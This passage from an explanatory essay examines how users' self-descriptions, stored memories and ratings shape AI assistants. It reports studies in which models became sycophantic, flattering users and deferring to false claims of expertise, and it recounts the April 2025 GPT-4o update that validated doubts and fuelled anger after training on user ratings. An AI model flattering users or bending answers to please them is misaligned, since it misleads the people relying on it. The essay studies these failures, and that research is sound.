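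Invented people can also end up in memory. One user asked ChatGPT for a more interesting job than travel writer for what was apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the new job, creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The entry used the character's name, but a later model would have to infer that it didn't describe the user or a friend.

### How stored context changes later answers

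The experiments with invented people showed that models tend to be more agreeable when given a profile that fits the user's question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

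They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with the student's memory profile.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
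|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini's increase, which the paper gives as 45%, is in percentage points, so the share of sycophantic replies more than doubled. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, was unaffected, so the effect isn't inevitable.

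In the first three models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the facts in it. Consistent with this, the increase in Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini didn't depend significantly on how accurately the model had understood the student's personality, and three models became more sycophantic even after long conversations that had nothing to do with any student. A user who adds false details to their profile may therefore be flattered about as much as one whose profile is accurate.

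The content of the profile did matter for politics. The students also rated how closely explanations of policy issues matched their own views. Explanations moved towards those views only when the model had worked out what they were, and by at most about half a point on a four-point scale. A conservative who poses as a liberal to test an assistant might therefore later get explanations with a slight liberal slant.

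Extraction can make matters worse by keeping what the user said and dropping the assistant's reply. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. They later asked models a question on the same subject, supplying either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that had been right without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

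On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole conversation. With notes from the three systems, Zep, MemOS and Mem0, it switched in 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The moral questions had only two answers, and a note about the user's principles may look like a legitimate reason to choose one of them.

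With Mem0, the assistant's response to the user's mistake in the earlier conversation made almost no difference. The rate of switching on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the mistake and 42.1% when it had criticised the mistake. But the rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. This suggests an easy remedy for someone like Goedecke, who could end the conversation by admitting that the draft was his. Nobody has tested, though, whether memory systems handle a withdrawn self-description as well as a withdrawn opinion.

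Stored notes help honest users by the same mechanism. When the user had been right and the model wrong, notes from the earlier conversation corrected 72–87% of the model's answers to moral questions and around 40% on science and medicine. A company that made its models distrust all notes would lose these corrections too.

The most alarming figures come from deliberately hard tests. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of stored facts about a user and a question that called for an objective answer. They used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if even one of three replies was bad. On the 200 tests of sycophancy, the median model failed 97.8% of the time. This percentage doesn't estimate how often memory distorts everyday answers.

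The comparisons within the benchmark are more useful. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the questions alone don't explain them. In tests with stored claims of expertise, models wrongly deferred to the supposed expert 92% of the time on average. A layman who claimed to be a doctor just to get a fuller answer might find, weeks later, that the assistant no longer corrects his medical mistakes.

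Filtering memories more strictly reduces sycophancy, but it also makes assistants less likely to use helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely matched the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A false claim of a medical degree is also likely to pass such a filter when the question is medical, which is when the claim can do the most harm.

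These three studies used memory profiles made by researchers, memory products sold to developers, or lists of facts written for the test, and none tested the memory inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that users' memories sometimes made sycophancy worse in its own product, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The company has redesigned its memory system twice since the version that produced the donated notes, so even that statement is a poor guide to the current system.

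### Do people tell a remembering assistant less?

Memory could also change what people say about themselves. If they are more careful with listeners they expect to meet again, they might hold more back from an assistant that remembers them, or describe themselves more flatteringly.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, tested part of this. In the trial, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI. One had summaries of the previous days' conversations. Another had a description of the participant based on a survey that everyone had filled in beforehand, covering their personality, habits and life events. The control version had no information about the participant and kept nothing from one day to the next.

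Participants rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them, but they didn't report holding back. In all three groups, people described their conversations as slightly deeper and more intimate with each session, and neither kind of personalisation changed this. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they regretted sharing information, and the estimated effects on regret were small (d = 0.08 for memory and 0.13 for the survey version).

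The researchers also counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages. The number rose over the five days in every group, and rose faster in the memory group (p = 0.011). Participants in that group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. This analysis was exploratory and needs replication, but if the effect is real, people told the assistant with memory more about themselves without feeling that they had.

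These results count against the idea that memory makes people disclose less, at least over five days. They don't show that people stayed honest, because Akbulut and colleagues measured how much participants disclosed, not whether it was true. Someone who wants to impress a familiar listener may talk more. Participants were also in a paid study with set topics and had already given a good deal of personal information in the survey, so they had less to lose than a person at home deciding whether to mention an affair.

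### Mistaken ideas about memory

People need a rough idea of how an assistant's memory works in order to manage what it remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, and found four views. Some thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data. A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, thought the system summarised conversations and stored the important points, which is close to the truth. The rest said they didn't know, and even an AI researcher among the interviewees had never used the feature.

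The first view leads people to start a new chat when they want a clean slate, for example after the model gets stuck on a bad instruction. This clears the current conversation. It worked completely before assistants had memory, and still does where memory is off. With memory on, a user who asks the same question as a beginner, a student and a professional in three separate chats may get a third answer that reflects what he said in the first chat. The system may also store three incompatible accounts of him, and he won't know he has anything to correct.

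Deleting a claim takes more work than many users would guess. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove a claim, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the claim but leaves the source in place. The summary that users can inspect may leave out things ChatGPT remembers, so a user could correct everything in it and still have a false claim elsewhere in his history.

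A note about one user doesn't alter the model, so the people who equated memory with training were wrong about the mechanism. But they had reason to worry, because OpenAI may also use remembered information for training. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed protected themselves by choosing carefully what to disclose, disguising details or avoiding the feature. Dash and colleagues propose software that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, more than 94% of reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. Nothing in such a message is false, but the assistant learns less about who is asking and why.

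### Which conversations reach training

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on which conversations they may use to train their models. The table combines OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's, which come from *How do you use personal data in model training*, *Is my data used for model training?* and a further help page.

| Type of conversation | May OpenAI train on it? | May Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|---|
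| Ordinary chat on a personal account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Chat in which the user rated a reply | Yes, the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Yes; it stores the whole conversation for up to five years |
| Temporary or incognito chat | No | No, even if the user allows training on other chats |
| Business account | Not by default | Not by default, unless the user gives feedback |

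Anthropic may also use conversations that it flags for safety review, including to train models that help enforce its rules.

These pages document what the companies allow themselves to do, but they don't show that any false claim has changed a model. For the layman's claim to change one, the company would have to select his conversation from a huge number, keep the claim when preparing the data, and use the conversation in a way that links the claim to the reply he liked. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. These steps probably remove names and addresses more reliably than "I'm a doctor", which identifies nobody, but this is a guess about an unpublished process.

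The rules could also change what share of the claims in the training data are false. Conversations that real doctors and lawyers have through an employer's account are excluded by default, but those of laymen who pose as doctors on personal accounts are included unless they opt out. If many professionals use work accounts, a larger share of professional claims will be false in the training data than in the assistant's conversations as a whole. However, people who pretend deliberately may know enough to use temporary chats, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

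Anthropic separates ratings from the user's identity, such as an email address, before using them. This protects people who share something sensitive, but it should also make false claims harder to catch, because a claim in a rated conversation is harder to check against what the same person said elsewhere. An assistant with memory can in principle detect that a user who claims to be a nurse this month claimed to be an accountant last month, but a reward model that processes each conversation separately can't make that comparison.

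### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training on users' ratings going wrong is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

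Besides adding the reward signal from users' ratings, the update changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation of how they combined to cause the problem an early assessment, and didn't say how much each had contributed. It is documented that the ratings went into training and that the resulting model was sycophantic. The company inferred that the ratings were an important cause, which is plausible because people in experiments also rate sycophantic replies more highly.

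User feedback influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the standard tests looked good, and OpenAI went with the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and thumbs-up ratings are unlikely to reveal it because users tend to rate sycophantic replies highly.

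Users who sincerely enjoy praise and click thumbs up are enough to produce this result, even if nobody lies about themselves and no labeler tries to steer the model. The episode shows that a company may train on what people reward in the moment and get a model that the company and many of the same people then reject. No one knows whether users pretending to be someone else have ever added to such an effect.

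*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help users who enjoy a compliment at first but later regret it, but it would do less for those who have learned to work around the flattery. A writer who says someone else wrote his drafts gets the criticism he wants and keeps coming back, so he counts as satisfied by this measure even though he has to deceive the model.

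## Can true preferences be recovered from adjusted reports?

When a layman says he is a doctor, the company has to work out both what sort of answer he wants and whether he is a doctor. Working out what he wants is fairly easy, since people who claim expertise probably want fuller answers. Whether he is likely to be a doctor depends on how many other people make the same claim falsely, and that number can change with what people gain by making it.

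Suppose a fifth of an assistant's users are experts in the subject they ask about, and 90% of those experts say so. If 5% of the other users also claim expertise, then out of 1,000 users, 180 experts and 40 others make the claim. So 180 of the 220 users who claim expertise, or 82%, are experts.

If people learn that experts get better answers, and 40% of non-experts start claiming expertise, the claimants will include the same 180 experts but also 320 non-experts. The probability that a claimant is an expert then falls to 180/500, or 36%. If everybody claimed expertise, it would fall to 20%, the same as the company's estimate before reading the message. A company that starts giving claimants better answers because it measured 82% could therefore cause the drop to 36% itself.

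### Why counting claims is not enough

The company can count how many users claim expertise but can't see which of them are experts. Quite different groups of users can produce the same count.

| Users who are experts | Experts who say so | Others who claim it | All users who claim it | Claimants who are experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% | 82% |
| 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
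| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Half of all users claim expertise in both of the last two rows. In one case the assistant should doubt most of them, and in the other it should believe nearly all of them. To see why the count can't separate the two, write e for the share of users who are experts, h for the share of experts who say so, and f for the share of others who pretend. The share of users who make the claim is then:

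c = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The company observes only c but has three unknowns to find. Even if it knew that h was 90%, a c of 50% would be consistent with any share of experts from 0 to 56%. With more conversations, the company could measure c more precisely, but that range would stay just as wide. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Ratings have the same problem. In an example from *Users as Annotators*, a user prefers model A's reply to model B's in 60% of comparisons. This could mean that people in general prefer A's replies 60% of the time and this user always pays attention, or that A's replies are always better and the user pays attention a fifth of the time and otherwise clicks at random. The clicks would look the same in both cases. Exaggeration adds to the problem by making a mild preference look strong.

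Preferences are harder to recover than expertise in one respect. Somebody could check a doctor's licence, but no document records how blunt a person would like an assistant to be. To infer true preferences from adjusted reports, a company needs either an assumption about how people decide what to say or information besides what they chose to say.

### What people can convey when lying is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when people say whatever serves them best. A sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. The sender ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth, and the messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

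Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives a simple numerical version that also applies to an assistant. Suppose a user's skill is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The assistant tries to pitch its reply at the user's level, but each user wants a reply pitched 0.1 higher. Users can't credibly state their exact skill, because everyone would overstate it slightly. But they can credibly use two labels, "beginner" for skill below 0.3 and "experienced" for skill above it.

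The assistant then pitches its replies at the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user with a skill of exactly 0.3 wants a reply at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so both labels suit her equally. Less skilled users prefer the lower pitch and more skilled users prefer the higher one, so nobody gains by using the wrong label. If users wanted replies only 0.02 above their level, up to five labels could work. If they wanted replies 0.25 or more above it, the assistant could learn nothing from the labels.

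In the expert example, the worst case is that every user wants to be treated as an expert regardless of skill. Laymen would then keep joining the 40% who pretend until pretending stopped working and the assistant could learn nothing from the claim. Wolitzky also points out that this outcome is always possible, even when the user's and assistant's interests agree. If the assistant ignores what users say about themselves, they have no reason to be accurate, and if they answer at random, the assistant is right to ignore them.

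Most laymen probably don't want to be treated as experts on everything, since they can't use an answer they can't follow. Self-descriptions are therefore somewhat informative even when people are willing to lie. Wolitzky describes another source of honesty, found by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller with two goods wants to sell one and doesn't care which. He can't credibly say that both are excellent, but he can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a user who would exaggerate every wish may still say truthfully whether detail or warmth matters more to him, so a company might learn more by asking users to rank their wishes than to rate them. Wolitzky questions how robust this kind of result is, because the seller might have a slight reason to favour one good over the other.

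All these results assume that people know how the listener will respond, and users of assistants mostly don't. They also assume that people don't mind lying, though many do. The theory is a better guide to when claims will stop being informative than to how informative they are now.

### Surveys that hide each person's answer

The company could ask its users whether they have pretended, and survey researchers have long looked for ways to get honest answers to such questions. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide what each person's answer means.

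Suppose the company surveys its users and asks each one to toss two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads responds to the statement "I have never falsely told the assistant that I was an expert". Everyone else responds to the opposite statement, "I have falsely told the assistant that I was an expert". Each user answers only "true" or "false", and nobody else knows which statement they are answering.

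Write p for the chance of getting the statement that admits pretending, here 3/4, and π for the share of users who have pretended. People who have pretended answer "true" when they get that statement, and people who haven't answer "true" when they get the other one. The expected share of "true" answers is therefore:

λ = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

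The formula breaks down if p is 1/2, because half the answers would be "true" whatever people had done. If 41% of users answer "true", π is (0.41 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 32%. The company knows that 50% of its users claim expertise, so if 32% claim it falsely, the other 18% claim it honestly, and 36% of claimants are experts. If only 27.5% had answered "true", π would be 5%, and 90% of claimants would be experts. The survey can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the count of claims couldn't.

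Each person keeps some privacy. In the first case, someone who answers "true" has a 59% chance of having pretended, which is hardly a confession. The company pays for this in precision. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, give the variance of the estimate from n people:

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

A direct question would have only the first term. With 1,000 users and π at 32%, the typical error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for honest answers to a direct question. The company would need about 4,400 users to reduce the error to 1.5 points.

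Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies in which the researchers already knew that every respondent had done the thing in question, and so could tell which answers were wrong. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods, but the results varied a lot between studies. In one study, 11% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 25% in face-to-face interviews. In another, randomised response did worse, with 28% of answers wrong compared with 16% in face-to-face interviews.

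The highest error rates came from a 1998 Dutch study by van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*. It surveyed people whom the authorities had already caught committing social security fraud, though the interviewers didn't know this. In face-to-face interviews 75% of the answers were wrong, and on a computer 81% were. Two versions of randomised response did better, but still left 51% and 54% of the answers wrong. The higher error rate on the computer also counts against the idea that people are always franker with machines.

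Everyone in these studies was guilty, so the studies can't show whether a technique makes innocent people appear guilty. This matters because the instructions are confusing. If everyone ignored Warner's instructions and answered at random, the estimate would be 50% whatever the truth, and that would look better than an interview that got 75% wrong. Wolter and Diekmann warn in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that such techniques can count "innocent" respondents as "guilty". A company could test for this by also asking whether people have done something almost nobody has, such as telling the assistant that they are an astronaut.

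List experiments, the indirect method in the studies that Blair and colleagues gathered, are easier to follow. One group of people sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.92, about 32% of people have done the sensitive thing. The averages are noisy. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of 0.9 in their counts, the error would be about 5.7 points, nearly twice that of the coin method. Anyone in the second group who reports that every statement is true also reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Most of the evidence on list experiments compares them with direct questions rather than with records, so it shows whether the two methods disagree but not which is right.

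In the bogus pipeline, researchers connect people to an impressive machine and falsely tell them it can detect lies. People who believe this tend to give less flattering answers about themselves. But without records to check against, researchers can't tell whether the extra admissions are true, and an anxious person may confess to something just to match what they expect the machine to show.

None of the three methods would work well inside a conversation. Randomised response and list experiments are designed to give a company information about users as a group while hiding each person's answer, so it can't use them to correct a false note in someone's memory profile. An assistant also needs to know what a user is like to help them. If randomised response hid their expertise, the assistant would pitch its reply partly at random. A company could run a bogus pipeline in a chat by telling users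 that the assistant can detect false claims, but this would deceive them and would stop working once people tested it.

The group figures would still be useful, because a rule like Anthropic's depends on the share of claims that are false. An ordinary anonymous survey might measure that share almost as well. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomised response helps most with highly sensitive topics, and pretending to a chatbot is probably not very shameful. Users could undermine either kind of survey if they expected honest answers to make the assistant more suspicious of them.

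### Cues that users do not control

An assistant could also judge a claim by how the user writes. Suppose 80% of the experts who claim expertise use certain technical terms correctly, but only 10% of the pretenders do. When 36% of claimants are experts, a claimant who uses the terms correctly is an expert with probability (0.18 × 0.8) / (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.1), or 82%. The assistant can then be as confident in the claim as it was before people began to pretend. A claimant who doesn't use the terms correctly has only an 11% chance of being an expert.

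To learn the figures of 80% and 10%, the company would normally need a group of users whose expertise it had checked. In principle, it could instead combine several signals, provided they were unrelated among experts and also among non-experts. Three yes-or-no signals can occur in eight combinations, which gives seven independent frequencies. These would be enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the share of experts and the rate of each signal in each group. But pretending makes the signals related, because a layman who claims to be a doctor is also more likely to use jargon.

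How useful such cues are depends on how well users can hide or fake them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, gave 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer one personal attribute, such as the writer's occupation or birthplace. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time when asked what a model could infer, compared with 40% for random guessing. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's on the same task.

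One text mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace", but the model could still infer that the writer was in Munich. A participant prevented this by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man. In a sample of 124 rewrites, participants mostly paraphrased, which worked 37% of the time, while making the text vaguer or more general worked about twice as often. The sample deliberately included similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing the methods.

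The participants in *Beyond PII* rewrote other people's text to hide a trait, which differs from faking a trait in their own words. About a tenth of the sampled rewrites added false or irrelevant details, and 58% of those blocked the inference, but the researchers didn't test whether the model treated the false details as true. Pretenders could also easily adapt by asking one assistant to rewrite a question in a doctor's vocabulary before sending it to another. If 40% of pretenders came to use the technical terms correctly, a claimant who used them would have only a 53% chance of being an expert.

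Models already form estimates of this kind, and explicit statements seem to affect them quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama 3.2 3B, tracked the model's internal estimate of the user's age group as one user replaced another. The estimate switched immediately when the text announced the change, but usually took one or two exchanges when it didn't. The new user's questions accompanied the announcement, so the announcement may not have caused the immediate switch by itself.

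Inference of this kind intrudes on privacy because it can't be limited to people who lie. It also reveals what people have honestly chosen to leave out, such as the autism that one user didn't mention to a model so that it wouldn't change the answer. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories and showed them the results. Participants rated 77% of 215 inferences accurate and were mostly curious rather than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One objected to an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity, a subject that felt risky in the current political climate.

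The tool also made mistakes that an assistant could easily make. One participant had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit. A system that relied on such cues to catch false claims would sometimes overrule true ones, and the user might never find out.

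### Showing users the model's picture of them

Users could correct such mistakes if they could see them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat interface that makes this possible. Simple classifiers estimate a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a Llama 2 model. The interface shows these estimates beside the chat and lets the user change them. In a test with 19 people, the estimates of age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average after six exchanges. Averaged over whole conversations, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

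A display like this shows users more than they could learn by asking the model. In the age study, Llama 3.2 3B overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked directly which age group a user belonged to, even though its internal estimates were accurate. Larger models may report their estimates more accurately.

A dashboard that lets users correct an assistant's picture of them gives the company those corrections, but they are still self-descriptions, and some of Chen and colleagues' participants used the controls to get better answers. One woman found that the answers improved when she set her gender to male, and said that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants also got more detailed answers this way. If the company stored such settings as facts, its picture of users would become less accurate. The dashboard also makes pretending easier,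 since users can change a setting with one click instead of writing a paragraph of invented biography.

The company can also learn from the same clicks why people pretend. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some earlier. When a participant did the same, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A company that fixed such differences would give users one less reason to misreport. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version called Latent Mirror, in which users could suppress one of the model's assumptions about them and compare the replies with and without it.

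Seven of the 19 participants worried about privacy, and some feared that advertisers would use the estimates. Monteiro and colleagues found similar concerns. On a five-point scale, their participants rated their comfort at 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services used it to act on their behalf. Participants wanted to correct some inferences but were willing to let others stand if they could restrict who used them. If the dashboard lets a user correct an inference but not restrict who uses it, the user can keep a true fact from advertisers only by replacing it with a false one. A setting that hides the fact from advertisers would let the user keep it accurate.

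### Weighting ratings and training raters

Companies could instead try to work out which ratings to trust. The method in *Users as Annotators* shows each user pairs of replies in which one comes from a stronger model. A careful user should usually prefer the stronger model's reply, while a careless one will choose it about half the time. If people in general prefer it with probability μ, and a user's attentiveness is η, from 0 to 1, the user chooses it with probability:

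1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The company can estimate μ by paying experts to judge a few dozen pairs, which provides the extra information needed to solve the identification problem here. In tests with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, the researchers kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. In one test, this model beat the untrained model in 67% of comparisons, versus 63% for a model trained on everyone's choices. In the other tests, the gain ranged from one to six percentage points.

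The simulated users were careless but not strategic. Suppose μ is 0.98 and a real user chooses honestly in 90% of comparisons but reverses his choice in the 10% that concern a subject he wants to influence. He will pick the stronger model's reply about 88% of the time, which gives him an apparent attentiveness of 0.8. He therefore looks much more careful than careless, and his false votes are concentrated where they do the most harm. A sincere user who prefers the weaker model's short replies could look careless and lose his influence. The company also has to link each user's ratings over time, so it can't fully separate ratings from identities, which Anthropic does to protect privacy.

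A layman who claims to be a doctor and rates the replies carefully passes this filter easily. His ratings are good evidence of what he likes, but they are still paired with a false description of him.

Other researchers try to change how people rate rather than decide whose ratings to keep. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to choose in the way a training algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short routes in a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A person might prefer the route that collects more points or the one that reflects better decisions, and these can conflict, for example when one route picks up a coin but leads away from the goal. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the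 choice.

The researchers first showed some participants the relevant score for each route, which moved their choices towards the intended rule. Training people to apply a rule also worked, with ten people per group. In a different game, newly trained people who had learned to count points still followed their rule more closely than untrained people, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not. The researchers suspect that the second group was tired, since their rule takes more effort to calculate. With nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question, asking either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effect was small, and only the question about outcomes produced a statistically significant change. The rewards learned from the choices were usually better.

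With this approach, the company knows what a choice is supposed to mean without collecting personal data. A developer might similarly ask labelers "Which reply would you want for yourself?" or "Which reply would suit the person described?" instead of asking which is better. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told participants how many points everything was worth, so nobody had a private preference to hide. Training of this kind can reduce misunderstanding, but it gives labelers no reason to be honest, and it may even help dishonest ones by teaching them exactly how the algorithm will interpret each choice. The median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues does limit what labelers can gain by lying, but only under strong assumptions about the form of everyone's preferences.

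### Checking the claim itself

The most direct remedy is to ask for proof of age or profession. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the economics of communication: cheap talk, and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Checking credentials lets a company move a claim from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure.

In the expert example, suppose that 90% of experts prove their expertise and that the check wrongly passes 1% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 180 experts and 8 others pass, so a verified user has a 96% chance of being an expert. That probability holds however much the others want to pretend, as long as they can't get better at beating the check. The company could also use the verified users to measure how often particular cues appear among experts.

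The burden falls partly on experts who don't want to prove their expertise. If only half of all experts prove it, 100 of the roughly 900 unverified users are experts, and the assistant will treat them much like laypeople. Some, such as a doctor asking about her own addiction, will have good reasons to stay unverified. Proof also usually includes a name, which the company could connect to everything else the user has typed. An outside service could reduce this risk by confirming only that a user is over 18 or holds a medical licence, but users would then have to trust that service.

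People who can't pass the check may borrow a verified account or get a qualified friend to ask for them. Others may switch to claims that nobody checks, such as being a doctor's carer or a medical novelist. Verification is therefore most worthwhile where a false claim could do serious harm, such as in requests for dangerous information that the company releases only to professionals. It is a clumsy way to find out how much detail someone wants, because even a verified cardiologist may want the plain version when the patient is her father.
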